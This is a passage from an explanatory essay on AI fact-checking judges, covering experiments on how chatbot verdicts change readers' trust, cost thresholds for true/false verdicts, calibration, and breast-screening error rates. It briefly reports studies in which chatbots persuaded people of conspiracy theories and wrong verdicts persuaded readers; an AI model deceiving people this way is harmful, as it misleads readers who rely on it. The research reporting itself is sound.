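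The researchers ran two studies with 705 Americans in total. Each participant rated their trust in eight recent political headlines on a five-point scale, discussed each headline with a chatbot, and rated it again. In the first study everyone used both chatbots, and in the second each participant chose one. The table gives the average change in trust, with the first study's figure first.

| Chatbot's verdict | True headline | False headline |
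|---|---|---|
| "True" | +0.93, +1.09 | +0.45, +0.27 |
| "False" | −0.96, −1.02 | −0.78, −0.85 |
| "Unverifiable" | −0.63, +0.19 | −0.49, −0.66 |

A false debunking lowered trust in a true headline by about one point, while a false endorsement raised trust in a false headline by less than half a point. Each false debunking therefore changed readers' trust two to four times as much as a false endorsement did. If action follows trust, a larger share of people would act on a false debunking, which would give it a higher cost in the cost formula.

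Trust in true headlines rose or fell by about a point, depending on the verdict, and trust in false headlines moved less in both directions, so readers weren't simply more ready to doubt than to believe. Perhaps people found some of the false headlines so implausible that they kept their own opinion, but the studies did not test this.

In the first study, where everyone used both a left-leaning and a right-leaning chatbot, people mostly followed the verdicts of either one. The main exception was that a correct "true" verdict raised trust less when both the chatbot and the headline were politically distant from the reader. In the second study, where people chose their chatbot, 89% of liberals chose the left-leaning one and 64% of conservatives chose the right-leaning one.

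Some of the change in these figures may come from participants being asked again or guessing what the researchers wanted, because nobody rated the headlines twice without talking to a chatbot in between. DeVerna's experiment avoids this problem. The averages for wrong verdicts here are also less certain, because wrong verdicts were much rarer than right ones.

He and colleagues suggest three reasons why their chatbots helped readers when ChatGPT had not: theirs could search the web, all the headlines in their study were recent, and participants could ask questions instead of reading a fixed answer. In another experiment, *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (2025), people who received personalised chatbot replies moved about three and a half times as far towards the truth as a control group.

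An AI judge's ability to persuade is a risk when its verdict is wrong. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) cites an experiment in which AI explanations defending wrong verdicts persuaded people more than accurate explanations did. The two GPT-5.1 studies don't show such an advantage, but they do show that readers often fail to notice wrong verdicts.

### Fact checks on request

Many people already ask AI to check whether claims are true. In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) collected 1,671,841 English-language fact-checking requests that users of the social network X made to the chatbots Grok and Perplexity between February and September 2025. These requests made up 7.6% of all interactions with the two chatbots.

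When both chatbots rated the same post, they agreed 52.6% of the time. In 13.6% of cases, one called the claim true and the other called it false, so at least one gave its readers a wrong verdict, assuming the claim was clearly true or false. On a sample of 100 posts, Grok agreed with human fact-checkers 54.5% of the time and Perplexity 57.7%. The fact-checkers agreed with each other only 64% of the time. Versions of Grok that the researchers accessed directly, rather than through X, did about as well as the humans.

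Renault and colleagues also ran a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans. The chatbots' fact checks changed the accuracy of people's beliefs by about as much as professional fact checks had in earlier studies. Republicans and Democrats responded differently when they knew a verdict came from Grok, but not when they knew it came from Perplexity. The chatbots in the study by He and colleagues had no famous name or owner, which may be why their politics mattered less.

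AI verdicts may also be replacing other checks. X lets its users write and rate corrections, called Community Notes, on each other's posts. Indicator, a news outlet, describes a working paper by Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou that found fewer requests for notes, fewer contributors, and fewer notes and ratings in the three months after Grok's launch on X than earlier trends projected. Something else may have caused part of the decline. If Grok caused it, a reader who gets a wrong verdict is also less likely to see a note that corrects it.

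### From belief to action

There is much less evidence about what readers do after a wrong verdict. The closest measure of behaviour in DeVerna's experiment was whether people said they would share a headline. ChatGPT's answers made people 11 points more willing to share the true headlines it affirmed, and about 10 points more willing to share the false ones it was unsure about. When it called true headlines false, people believed them less, but their willingness to share them did not change significantly.

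Sharing a headline is also very different from throwing out a heater or postponing surgery. Someone with that much at stake might check a verdict elsewhere, or might act on it at once because waiting seems dangerous. None of these experiments shows which is more common, so most estimates of the harm from wrong verdicts rely on a guess about the share of people who act on them. A 20-minute experiment also can't show the effects of months of use. Over that time, readers might stop trusting an AI judge after catching several mistakes, or come to rely on it more if they never notice one.

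Some evidence suggests that correcting a false claim soon after people hear it can undo its effect on their beliefs. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), a chatbot argued for conspiracy theories and raised people's belief in them. The researchers then told participants that it had misled them, and another chatbot rebutted its false claims. Belief ended up 5.8 points lower than it had been before the first conversation. This is encouraging for cases where an AI endorses a falsehood, but every participant received a correction that addressed the chatbot's exact claims, and chatbot users rarely get one. The experiment also doesn't show whether people regain belief in a truth that a chatbot has talked them out of.

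### Doubt that spreads to true claims

Even correct warnings about falsehoods can make people doubt other things that are true. Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* with 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. Participants saw two posts on an imitation of Facebook. The posts contained fact checks, media literacy tips, or news coverage of misinformation, with two versions of each. Participants then rated the accuracy of three true and two invented statements on a four-point scale, and the researchers compared their ratings with a control group's.

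In the United States, five of the six versions lowered belief in the false statements, by 0.14 to 0.37 points. Four of the six also lowered belief in the true statements, by 0.10 to 0.13 points. One set of tips, which taught people to look for bias, lowered belief in the true statements but not in the false ones. In Poland, only the fact checks lowered belief in the false statements, while four of the six versions lowered belief in the true ones. None of the effects in Hong Kong was statistically significant, perhaps because the participants there were younger.

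Fact checks did better than the tips and the news coverage. In the United States, both versions of the fact checks lowered belief in falsehoods much more than belief in truths, and they were the only interventions in any country that improved discernment. In Poland, one kind of news coverage made discernment worse.

The effects were small, and they had all disappeared a week later in the United States, the only country with a follow-up survey. A single warning therefore seems to do little lasting harm or good. The effects might persist in people who see such warnings every day, but nobody has established this.

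General warnings carry a similar risk, because readers have to work out for themselves which claims to doubt. In *Misinformation does not reduce trust in accurate search results* (Williams-Ceci, Macy and Naaman, 2024), 3,196 people saw pages of search results about Covid-19 across three experiments. A false result near the top of the page did not reduce trust in the accurate results below it. But in the third experiment, a banner saying that the sources' reputations were unknown did reduce trust in accurate results. The researchers couldn't establish whether it also reduced trust in the false ones.

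That loss of trust was not entirely unreasonable, because the third experiment used questions on which medical sources disagreed and attributed the results to websites that few people recognised. Still, the banner didn't give readers the help they needed to tell good results from bad ones.

### When most news is true

Most of what people read is true, so a small loss of belief in the truth can matter a great deal. *Fighting misinformation or fighting for information?* (Acerbi, Altay and Mercier, 2022) collected estimates of how much misinformation people see. In the United States, it made up between 0.7% and 6% of the news people read online, and estimates for France, Germany and Britain were no higher than 5%. These studies mostly counted everything from an unreliable source as misinformation.

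In Hoes's American experiment, the fact check that named the source of a false claim lowered belief in false statements by 0.35 points and in true ones by 0.11. The table adds up these changes over 1,000 statements that somebody reads, assuming the fact check had the same effect on every one.

| | 500 true, 500 false | 950 true, 50 false |
|---|---|---|
| Belief lost in false statements | 176 points | 18 points |
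| Belief lost in true statements | 53 points | 101 points |
| Net effect | 123 points better | 83 points worse |

The same fact check does good in the first column and harm in the second. If a one-point change in belief matters equally for true and false statements, the fact check does more good than harm only when at least 23% of what people read is false. If only 5% is false, believing a falsehood would have to be about six times as bad as doubting a truth for the fact check to be worthwhile. Better discernment on a balanced test therefore doesn't guarantee a benefit in ordinary reading.

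Acerbi and colleagues ran a simulation that assumed 5% of news is misinformation and that people accept 60% of reliable news and 30% of misinformation. Under these assumptions, a reader of 1,000 items would wrongly accept 15 pieces of misinformation and fail to accept 380 reliable ones. Stopping people from believing any misinformation would correct only the first 15 errors. By this calculation, raising acceptance of reliable news from 60% to about 61.6% would do as much good, though in the simulation, an increase of one percentage point was enough.

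Some falsehoods do far more harm than most truths do good. Acerbi and colleagues answer this objection by arguing that a true report could counter each false one, so accepting the true report would be worth as much as rejecting the false one. That holds for a false cure and the report that debunks it, but most of the 950 true items in the example have nothing to do with a dangerous falsehood, and failing to believe a football score does almost no harm. Their argument shows how many times more harmful believing a falsehood must be than disbelieving a truth before fighting falsehoods becomes the better use of effort, but it doesn't show that the harm is never that lopsided.

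The 5% figure also leaves out private posts, group chats and memes, and it may be too low for poorer countries. More importantly, users tend to ask an AI judge about posts they find suspicious, so the claims it sees aren't a random sample of what people read. Professional fact-checkers also choose claims that look doubtful, and more than 75% of the claims in a large international database of fact checks turned out to be false or misleading. The argument from base rates is therefore strongest against judges that label everything in a news feed, and against general lessons in skepticism that people apply to everything they read. It is much weaker against a chatbot that answers questions about suspicious posts.

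### Labelling only the falsehoods

Many platforms attach warnings to false stories and leave true ones unlabelled. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020), in *The Implied Truth Effect*, found that this can make false stories without warnings more believable. In two online experiments, they showed a total of 6,739 Americans true and false headlines laid out like Facebook posts, according to MIT News. When some of the false headlines carried warnings, people rated the headlines without warnings as more accurate.

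The review *Responses to digital disinformation as part of hybrid threats* explains that when a story has no warning label, readers can't tell whether nobody has checked it or somebody has checked it and found it true. Readers who assume it was checked treat the missing label as an endorsement, so an AI judge that misses a falsehood can seem to endorse it without giving any verdict.

Putting "Verified" tags on stories that had been checked and found true removed the problem. A rough calculation with the figures from He and colleagues' first study suggests that such tags can also make up for the harm that false debunkings do. Suppose a judge labels 950 true headlines and 50 false ones, is right 90% of the time, and changes readers' trust as much as the chatbots' verdicts did.

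If the judge shows only its "false" labels, it lowers trust in 45 false headlines by a total of about 35 points and in 95 true headlines by a total of about 91 points, so on this measure it does more harm than good. If it also shows its "true" labels, it raises trust in the other 855 true headlines by a total of about 795 points and in five false headlines by a total of only about 2 points.

A short label probably has less effect than a conversation, and the same amount of misplaced trust may do much more harm with some headlines than with others. The harm from one "Verified" tag on a fraudulent investment could outweigh the good from hundreds of tags on ordinary news. But a judge that labels only falsehoods gives up most of its chance to help people believe what is true.

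### Better judgement without more doubt

In DeVerna's experiment, human fact checks raised discernment by 18 points among people who judged whether headlines were true, and by 9 points among those who said what they would share. Most of the gain came from true headlines, which people became almost 16 points more likely to believe, while belief in false headlines barely changed. Pfänder and Altay found that people tend to doubt true news, which helps explain why confirming true headlines helped readers more than warning them about false ones.

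This doesn't prove that people are better fact-checkers than machines. One of the researchers wrote the human fact checks, giving a clear, correct verdict in each and telling readers whether the publisher was trustworthy, whereas ChatGPT had given uncertain answers about most of the true headlines. The researchers also tested the human fact checks about a year after the rest of the experiment, at the request of reviewers, so participants weren't randomly assigned between these and the other conditions. Correct verdicts from the GPT-5.1 chatbots raised trust in true headlines too, which suggests that clear, accurate answers matter more than who writes them.

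Fact-checkers can't keep up with every new claim, so some researchers try to teach people to judge claims for themselves. For *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026) analysed 214,646 fact-checked claims in 51 languages to identify the methods of persuasion used in misinformation. They grouped the methods into 13 kinds, including appeals to authority and to fear, and recorded which ones tend to appear together. For example, conspiracy theories often appear with fabricated information and appeals to fear.

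The researchers then randomly assigned 749 American adults to one of five groups. The first received no briefing, and the second received a simple prompt to think about accuracy. The third learned about persuasion techniques and practised spotting them. The fourth received the same lesson with a reminder that persuasive language doesn't make a claim false, and the fifth received only the reminder. Everyone rated how believable 20 claims were on a seven-point scale. Seven of the claims were true, and an AI model had written the 13 false ones.

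The lesson with the reminder widened the gap between ratings of true and false claims by 0.23 points, which was not statistically significant. On topics people found unfamiliar, the gap widened by 0.42 points (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.80), while on familiar topics it hardly changed. Average belief in true claims was between 5.08 and 5.09 in all five groups, so there was no sign of the wider doubt that Hoes and colleagues found.

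That last result matters most to anybody worried about false debunkings, but the test could rule out only changes larger than 0.3 standard deviations. Hoes and colleagues found increases in doubt of about 0.15 to 0.2 standard deviations in the United States, so this test could have missed a similar effect, although the nearly identical averages make that less likely. People also reported how familiar they were with each topic after the briefing, which might have influenced their answers. And 15% of those who received a lesson dropped out, compared with 8% of the others, so the people who stayed may have been more motivated.

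Guo and colleagues gave the same briefings to AI models that rated claims while role-playing as American adults. With the lesson and the reminder, GPT-4o-mini rated true claims as more believable and false ones as less believable, and the gap between them grew from 0.77 to 2.06 points. Gemini 2.5 Flash needed the reminder, because with the lesson alone its average rating of true claims fell from 5.26 to 4.82 while its rating of false claims did not fall. The lesson had led it to mark claims down for persuasive language even when they were true. A developer who tells an AI judge to look out for manipulation should therefore test it on true claims that use the same language, such as an urgent and frightening warning about contaminated formula.

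## Turning costs into a threshold

Once a developer has estimated the cost of each error, they can calculate the probability at which an AI judge should switch from "false" to "true". The calculation here assumes that the judge must give one of those two verdicts. A judge that may also answer "unsure" needs two thresholds.

### The break-even probability

Let p be the probability that a claim is true, D the cost of a false debunking, and E the cost of a false endorsement. Correct verdicts cost nothing.

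Affirming the claim is a mistake only if the claim is false, which has a probability of 1 − p, so affirming costs (1 − p)E on average. Denying it is a mistake only if it is true, so denying costs pD on average. Affirming is cheaper when

(1 − p)E < pD

Adding pE to both sides gives E < p(D + E), so the judge should affirm when

p > E / (D + E)

If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. If a false endorsement is four times as bad as a false debunking, the threshold is 4/5, or 0.8. If a false debunking is four times as bad, the threshold is 1/5, or 0.2. The threshold depends only on this ratio, so a developer doesn't need a dollar figure for either error.

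For the space heater warning, D was $120,000 and E was $12,000, which gives a threshold of about 9%. The rule picks the verdict with the lower expected cost, even if the other is more likely to be correct, so the judge would say "true" about a claim with a 10% probability. That makes sense if owners treat the verdict as advice to unplug the heater. But it misleads anyone who takes "true" to mean "probably true", and readers who notice that most such verdicts are wrong may stop acting on them. When the threshold is far from 50%, the developer should word the verdict as advice or let the judge withhold it.

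D and E each measure how much worse the wrong verdict is than the right one for the same claim. In *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, the computer scientist Charles Elkan (2001) warns that people easily measure different costs from different starting points. In his example, a bank earns 1 unit when a customer repays a loan and loses 5 when a customer defaults. Refusing a customer who would repay forfeits 1 unit, so D is 1. If the bank counted that unit both as a gain from approving such customers and as a loss from refusing them, D would double, and the threshold for approving a loan would fall from 83% to 71%.

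### How much evidence the judge needs

In terms of odds, the judge should affirm when p / (1 − p) is greater than E/D. By Bayes' rule, those odds are the prior odds (the odds before seeing the evidence) multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times likelier the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. The judge should therefore affirm when

likelihood ratio > (E/D) × prior odds against the claim

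The table applies this to three streams of claims, with E four times D. The last two columns show what happens when the evidence has a likelihood ratio of 9.

| Claims that are true | Prior odds against a claim | Likelihood ratio needed | Probability after the evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 to 9 | 0.44 | 99% | "True" |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 4 | 90% | "True" |
| 10% | 9 to 1 | 36 | 50% | "False" |

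The threshold is 80% in every row, but the evidence needed to reach it varies about eightyfold. In the first stream, the judge should affirm a claim even when the evidence points slightly against it, because the claim started at 90%. A developer who raises the threshold because most incoming claims are false counts the base rate twice, since p already includes it.

That is only true if p includes the right base rate. Elkan gives a formula for adjusting probabilities when a classifier moves from one population to another. It multiplies the old odds by the new prior odds and divides by the old prior odds. For example, if a judge trained on equal numbers of true and false claims rates a claim 90% likely to be true, that claim is only 50% likely to be true in a stream where 10% of claims are true. The formula assumes that the proportion of true claims has changed but the kinds of true and false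 claims have not.

### Where the rule comes from

The principle of choosing the action with the best expected result comes from decision theory, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out in 1944 and Leonard Savage extended to statistics in 1954. Versions of the threshold are older. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) traces its cost model to a 1922 paper by Anders Ångström on weather warnings. In that model, a precaution costs C whether or not bad weather comes, and bad weather causes a loss of L if no precaution was taken. The precaution is worthwhile when the probability of bad weather exceeds C/L. If covering a crop costs $100 and a frost would destroy $1,000 worth of it, the farmer should cover it whenever the chance of frost is above 10%.

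Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer brought the idea to medicine, most fully in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980). Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, give their treatment threshold as

1 / (1 + B/H)

where B is the net benefit of treating a patient who has the disease and H is the net harm of treating one who doesn't. If the claim is "this patient has the disease", B is the cost of a false debunking and H the cost of a false endorsement, so the formula is the same as E / (D + E).

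Pauker and Kassirer also used thresholds to decide when a test is worth doing. A test can change the treatment only if its result could move the probability of disease across the threshold. In an example from the US National Academies, an abnormal exercise test would put that probability at 98% and a normal one at 76%. If the treatment threshold is 50%, the patient gets treated either way, so the test is pointless. If the threshold is 80%, the patient gets treated only if the test is abnormal. An AI judge can use the same reasoning to decide whether to run another search before giving its verdict.

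Elkan's paper applied the rule to machine learning, where standard methods were designed to maximize the number of correct answers and so implicitly used a threshold of 0.5. Developers often made a classifier more cautious by changing the mix of examples it learned from, and Elkan worked out the right adjustment. For a threshold of 0.8, the training set should contain four times as many negative examples (here, false claims) as before. But he argued that this has little effect on some common learning methods, and recommended learning probabilities from the unaltered data and applying the costs afterwards. This advice suits AI judges, because a developer can then change the costs without retraining the model.

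### Choosing a point on the curve

Each threshold gives a judge a different catch rate and a different rate of false debunking. Plotting the first against the second produces the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. A better judge has a higher curve, and the threshold determines where on the curve the judge operates. *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) explains that the slope at any point measures how strict the threshold is there.

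Suppose the judge becomes slightly more sceptical. It catches a few more false claims, each worth E, and wrongly doubts a few more true ones, each costing D. The change is worthwhile until the gain equals the loss, which happens where

slope = (D/E) × (share of claims that are true ÷ share that are false)

The imaginary judge from the first section caught 90% of false claims and wrongly doubted 10% of true ones. The table shows the best cutoffs for that judge in the stream of 900 true claims and 100 false ones, assuming the evidence follows two bell curves of equal width.

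| Costs | Threshold | False claims caught | True claims wrongly doubted | Flag precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D is four times E | 0.2 | 45 of 100 | 3 of 900 | 93% |
| Equal | 0.5 | 66 of 100 | 15 of 900 | 82% |
| E is four times D | 0.8 | 83 of 100 | 50 of 900 | 63% |

If the two errors are equally bad, the judge makes about 49 mistakes at the best cutoff, compared with 100 at the original cutoff, which would suit a stream with equal numbers of true and false claims. The new cutoff reduces mistakes by taking into account that most of the claims are true, without making the judge any better at telling true from false.

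The calculation can also be run in reverse, to find how much worse one error must be than the other to justify a given setting. When the developers in the earlier example told this judge to be more sceptical, it caught 98% of false claims and wrongly doubted roughly 30% of true ones. In this stream, that setting is the best choice only if a false endorsement is about 65 times as bad as a false debunking. The developers might believe that about fraudulent investments but would be unlikely to believe it about football scores.

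The National Academies' *The Optimal Criterion for Positivity in Screening* works through a similar example for a slow-growing cancer. Early detection adds half a year of life, and a false alarm takes away a twentieth of a year, so the probability threshold is about 9%. If 10% of the people screened have the cancer, the best cutoff catches 80% of cases and flags 17% of healthy people. If only 1% have it, the best cutoff catches 42% of cases and flags 1% of healthy people. The stricter cutoff misses more cancers in order to avoid false alarms among the much larger number of healthy people.

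### When the probabilities are wrong

The threshold is right only for calibrated probabilities. Suppose only 80% of the claims that a judge rates 95% likely are true. If the cost ratio calls for a threshold of 80%, the judge should affirm only claims it rates above 95%.

Miscalibration does no harm when it leaves a probability on the same side of the threshold. At a threshold of 80%, rating a claim 99% likely when it is really 85% likely doesn't change the verdict, but rating a claim 82% likely when it is really 78% likely does. Developers should therefore check calibration most carefully near the threshold they intend to use.

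One remedy is to recalibrate the probabilities. Another is to ignore the formula and find the best cutoff by trial. Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) did this in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*. They gave models descriptions of patients that doctors had already judged, and asked for the probability that each patient needed emergency care. The models ranked the patients well, giving a random emergency a higher probability than a random non-emergency between 95% and 99% of the time. But most models' probabilities were poorly calibrated, so the researchers picked the cutoff with the lowest total cost for each model and cost ratio.

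This works if the model still ranks cases well and the relationship between its probabilities and the outcomes stays the same. It also needs enough reviewed cases. The main comparison had only 64 emergencies, many of them variations on the same descriptions, so a cutoff that fitted them best might do worse on new patients.

A model update can make an old cutoff wrong. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) compares decisions made with a cutoff chosen before further training to decisions made with one chosen afterwards. If training inflates the probabilities but keeps them in the same order, the old cutoff gives worse decisions, and choosing a new one fixes them. A new cutoff can't fully fix the decisions if training also changes the order.

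### When costs differ between claims

A single threshold for every claim is wrong if some mistakes are much more harmful than others. Elkan's example is a bank deciding whether to approve a credit card payment that may be fraudulent. Approving a legitimate payment earns the bank 2% of the amount, and approving a fraudulent one loses all of it. Refusing a legitimate payment costs $20 because it annoys the customer, while refusing a fraudulent one is worth $20 because it may prevent more fraud. With these figures, the bank should approve a $20 payment if it is at least 66% likely to be legitimate. The threshold rises to 85% for a $100 payment and 96% for a $1,000 payment.

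If the bank used an 85% threshold for every payment, it would approve a $1,000 payment with a 10% chance of being fraudulent. Approving it would lose the bank $82 on average, compared with $16 for refusing it.

The remedy is to estimate the costs for each claim as well as its probability, as Elkan recommends in *How to deal with the case when one class is rare?* (2001). An AI judge rarely has a figure like the size of a payment to work from, but it could sort claims into groups, such as product warnings, medical cures, accusations and trivia, and use a different threshold for each. A claim sorted into the wrong group would get the wrong threshold, so a judge that can't tell which group a claim belongs to should ask what the user plans to do with the answer.

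Models don't always recognize when they need to ask for a missing cost. *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) tested six small models on decisions in which an irrelevant sentence sometimes replaced one or both error costs. When asked for a short answer, the models identified which costs were missing, if any, in only 11% to 43% of cases. After training on similar problems, five of the six did so at least 93% of the time.

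### When nobody can state the costs

Sometimes the people responsible for a judge can't agree on the cost ratio, or have no basis for estimating it. If they don't choose one, some ratio still applies. Scoring judges by accuracy assumes that both errors cost the same. Flores and colleagues found that accuracy was the most common measure at two of the three machine-learning conferences they surveyed. A model given no instructions about costs also behaves according to some ratio. In the emergency study, this ratio varied widely between models and changed with how much reasoning a model did.

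A range is often easier to agree on than a single number. If the developers agree only that a false endorsement is between two and ten times as bad as a false debunking, the threshold is somewhere between 67% and 91%. The judge can affirm every claim above 91% and deny every claim below 67%, whichever ratio in that range is right. The disagreement affects only the claims in between, so the developers should count those claims before arguing further about the ratio.

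The best judge can also depend on the range of thresholds considered. Flores and colleagues compared four models that predict breast cancer, to decide which women should take the preventive drug tamoxifen. Experts disagree about whether the risk threshold for offering it should be 1.66%, 2% or 3%. Those thresholds imply that failing to treat a woman who will develop cancer is between about 32 and 59 times as bad as treating one who won't. One model, tuned to a 2% threshold, had the highest average cost across all possible thresholds, but between 1.66% and 3% its average cost was about 18% lower than that of any other model.

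Cost curves graph the same kind of comparison, plotting expected cost across a range of error costs and base rates. Drummond and Holte (2006) recommend judging classifiers over such a range instead of at one assumed setting. *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (2025) explains that each cutoff is a straight line on the graph, and that the lowest line at any point shows the best cutoff for those conditions.

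Another approach is to limit the more serious error without assigning it a cost. *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* (2026) considers systems that screen for harmful messages and measures the share of allowed messages that are harmful. A developer could similarly require that no more than 2% of a judge's "true" verdicts be wrong. This limit is easy to explain and check, but its strictness depends on the base rate. The imaginary judge would meet it in the mostly true stream, where about 1% of its "true" verdicts are wrong, but far exceed it in the even stream, where 10% are. Limiting one error also doesn't establish how many errors of the other kind are acceptable, so the developer should work out what cost ratio the limit implies.

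### Counting the same cost twice

An AI judge can easily blur Douglas's distinction between harm and evidence. Suppose a claim is 85% likely to be true and a false endorsement is four times as bad as a false debunking. The threshold for affirming the claim is then 80%, so the judge should affirm it. But if the judge has already divided the odds by four out of caution, it will report a probability of about 59% and deny the claim. It is then acting as if a false endorsement were 16 times as bad, which corresponds to a threshold of 94%.

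The same thing happens if a developer trains a model on four times as many false claims to make it cautious, and then applies a threshold of 80% to its probabilities. The extra false claims have already lowered those probabilities, so the developer should either use a threshold of 50% or convert the probabilities back before applying the 80% threshold.

Language models can also make this mistake without special training. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues asked small models for a probability based on the evidence alone, then asked again with the same evidence plus a decision and its costs. When the models gave short answers, their probabilities moved by roughly 16 to 24 percentage points more than random variation would explain. Between a quarter and a half of their decisions also contradicted the probability they had just stated. Training the models to keep their original probability reduced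 the excess movement to between 2 and 12 points.

The wording of a claim can cause double counting. Djulbegovic and colleagues describe medical cases in which doctors define a disease by the outcome that treatment should prevent, such as another blood clot in a patient who has already had one. The outcome is then counted in both the probability of disease and the harm of leaving it untreated. They propose taking the underlying condition as certain and setting a threshold for the risk of the outcome instead. The claim "this heater is dangerous" causes a similar problem for an AI judge, because "dangerous" already combines the chance of a fire with how bad it would be. The judge can keep severity out of the probability by assessing the claim "this heater can catch fire in normal use" instead.

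The main safeguard is to ask the model for a probability without mentioning costs, then apply the threshold in ordinary software. This also avoids relying on the model to use the costs correctly. Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models*, asked four older models to classify 768 patients as at high or low risk of diabetes. They varied how many times worse one error was than the other, and worded this ratio in three ways. Raising the cost of a missed case should produce more "high" answers, and raising the cost of a false alarm should produce fewer. Only two of the 12 combinations of model and wording passed this test. Many models reacted to a larger number in the same way, whichever error it described.

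Newer models do better. In the emergency study, GPT-5.4 followed the stated cost ratios closely, and Claude Fable 5 adjusted in the right direction but too little when the ratios were extreme. A developer who puts the costs in the prompt can check for double counting by changing only the costs and asking again. The probability should stay the same, even if the verdict changes.

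## What medical screening shows about false alarms

Doctors were measuring both errors before anyone studied AI judges, and breast screening is one of the best-documented cases. Health services offer mammograms (breast X-rays) to millions of women without symptoms. Few of these women have cancer and most alarms are false, but a missed cancer can kill. Further tests can settle whether an alarm was right, and cancer registries record many of the cancers that screening missed.

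A mammogram in effect tests the claim that a woman has no breast cancer. Recalling a healthy woman for more tests (a false alarm) is therefore a false debunking, and missing a cancer is a false endorsement.

### A thousand mammograms

England invites women aged 50 to 70 for a mammogram every three years. According to NHS England's *Women attending first NHS mammogram hits 10-year high* (2026), the programme screened 2.15 million women in 2024–25 and found 19,291 cancers, or 9 for every 1,000 women. NHS England's *Record breast screening level* (2025) reports that 68,664 women were recalled for further checks in 2023–24 and 16,677 of them had cancer, so about three in four recalls were false alarms. If that share stayed the same in 2024–25, screening 1,000 women found 9 cancers and raised about 28 false alarms.

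Misses are harder to count, because nobody does a biopsy on a woman whose mammogram looks normal. According to a Public Health England information sheet, about 3 in every 1,000 women with a normal result develop breast cancer before their next appointment. Doctors call these interval cancers. Most of them grew after the mammogram, some were already there but didn't show up on it, and a few may have been overlooked by the people who read it. Counting every interval cancer as a miss wrongly includes the ones that grew later, and it also leaves out slow-growing cancers that one mammogram missed and the next one found.

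| Per 1,000 women screened | Recalled | Not recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 9 | 3 |
| No cancer | 28 | 960 |

By this count, screening catches 75% of cancers and raises a false alarm for about 3% of healthy women. Its multiplier, the catch rate divided by the false alarm rate, is about 26, almost three times that of the imaginary judge in the first section. Yet its flag precision is only 24%, because 12 women in 1,000 have cancer. The imaginary judge's flag precision would be about 10% for the same women. A programme that recalled nobody would find no cancers, yet it would classify 988 women in 1,000 correctly, compared with 969 for the real programme.

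False alarms are much more common in the United States. *Cumulative Probability of False-Positive Results After 10 Years of Screening* (Ho, Bissell and colleagues, 2022) cites figures showing that 12% of women are recalled after a digital mammogram and that cancer is found in 4.4% of those recalls. That is about 22 false alarms for each cancer found, compared with three in England. Part of the gap comes from the base rate, since many American women start screening at 40 and go every year, which leaves fewer new cancers to find each time. But American radiologists also recall about three times the share of women that English radiologists do.

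Small error rates add up when people take a test repeatedly. Ho and colleagues estimated from almost 3 million mammograms that between 50% and 56% of women screened every year for ten years get at least one false alarm, depending on the type of mammogram. For women screened every two years, the range is 36% to 38%. An AI judge that checks long documents has the same problem. If it wrongly doubts 3% of true claims, and its mistakes are independent, it has a 46% chance of wrongly doubting at least one claim in an article containing 20 true ones.

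### The harm on each side

The best-known British estimate of the benefit of breast screening comes from an independent panel led by Michael Marmot, which reported in 2012. The panel found that inviting women to 20 years of screening lowers deaths from breast cancer by about 20%, and that screening prevents one death for every 180 women who attend (quoted in Lee and Peters, 2013, *Letter in response to "Cherry-picking of evidence"*). That amounts to 1,300 lives saved a year across the UK, according to *Breast screening a personal choice* (2014), a blog post from UKHSA, the country's public health agency.

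A woman who accepts every invitation has about seven mammograms. At current rates, 1,000 such women would have about 63 cancers found and 196 false alarms, and the panel's estimate implies that five or six of them would avoid dying of breast cancer. For each death prevented, there would be about 11 detected cancers and 35 false alarms. These ratios are rough because they combine recent detection rates with a benefit estimated from much older trials. Still, they show that most of the detected cancers would not lead to a prevented death, because many of the women would have survived a later diagnosis and some die despite the early one.

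Other women are diagnosed with breast cancers that grow so slowly that they would never have caused harm. This is called overdiagnosis. Doctors can't tell which cancers these are, so they offer treatment for all of them, and some women have surgery or radiotherapy they don't need. The current NHS leaflet for women invited to screening describes overdiagnosis, rather than false alarms, as the main risk. The table above counts an overdiagnosed cancer as a success because the test correctly detected a cancer.

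Cancer Research UK's *Some women still don't understand overdiagnosis risk in breast screening* (2014) reports that about three women are overdiagnosed for every life saved. Later estimates are mostly lower. A 2023 cohort study, *Benefits and harms of breast cancer screening*, estimated 1.25 for each death avoided, and its review of earlier work found that most other published estimates were slightly more favourable to screening.

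Overdiagnosis percentages are hard to compare because researchers divide by different totals. The panel estimated that 11% of the cancers diagnosed in women invited to screening were overdiagnosed. *Change in effectiveness of mammography screening with decreasing breast cancer mortality* reports that the share was about 20% when the panel counted only cancers diagnosed during the years of screening.

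Even with an agreed definition, the estimate can depend on one small correction. Blyuss, Dibden and colleagues (2022), in *A case–control study to evaluate the impact of the breast screening programme*, compared the screening histories of 57,493 English women who had breast cancer with those of 105,653 women who didn't. From these, they estimated how many more cancers doctors diagnose by age 77 in women who attend every screening than in women who attend none. Without any correction, they estimated that 9.5% of the cancers found by screening were overdiagnosed.

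But women who choose to attend screening may have a higher risk of cancer anyway. Women whose last mammogram was more than nine years earlier had 5% higher odds of a diagnosis than women who had never had one, and Blyuss and colleagues reasoned that screening couldn't explain the difference so long afterwards. When they removed that 5% from all their results, the estimate fell to 3.7% (95% confidence interval 0.8% to 17.4%). The panel's estimate and the newer one may therefore differ less than they seem to.

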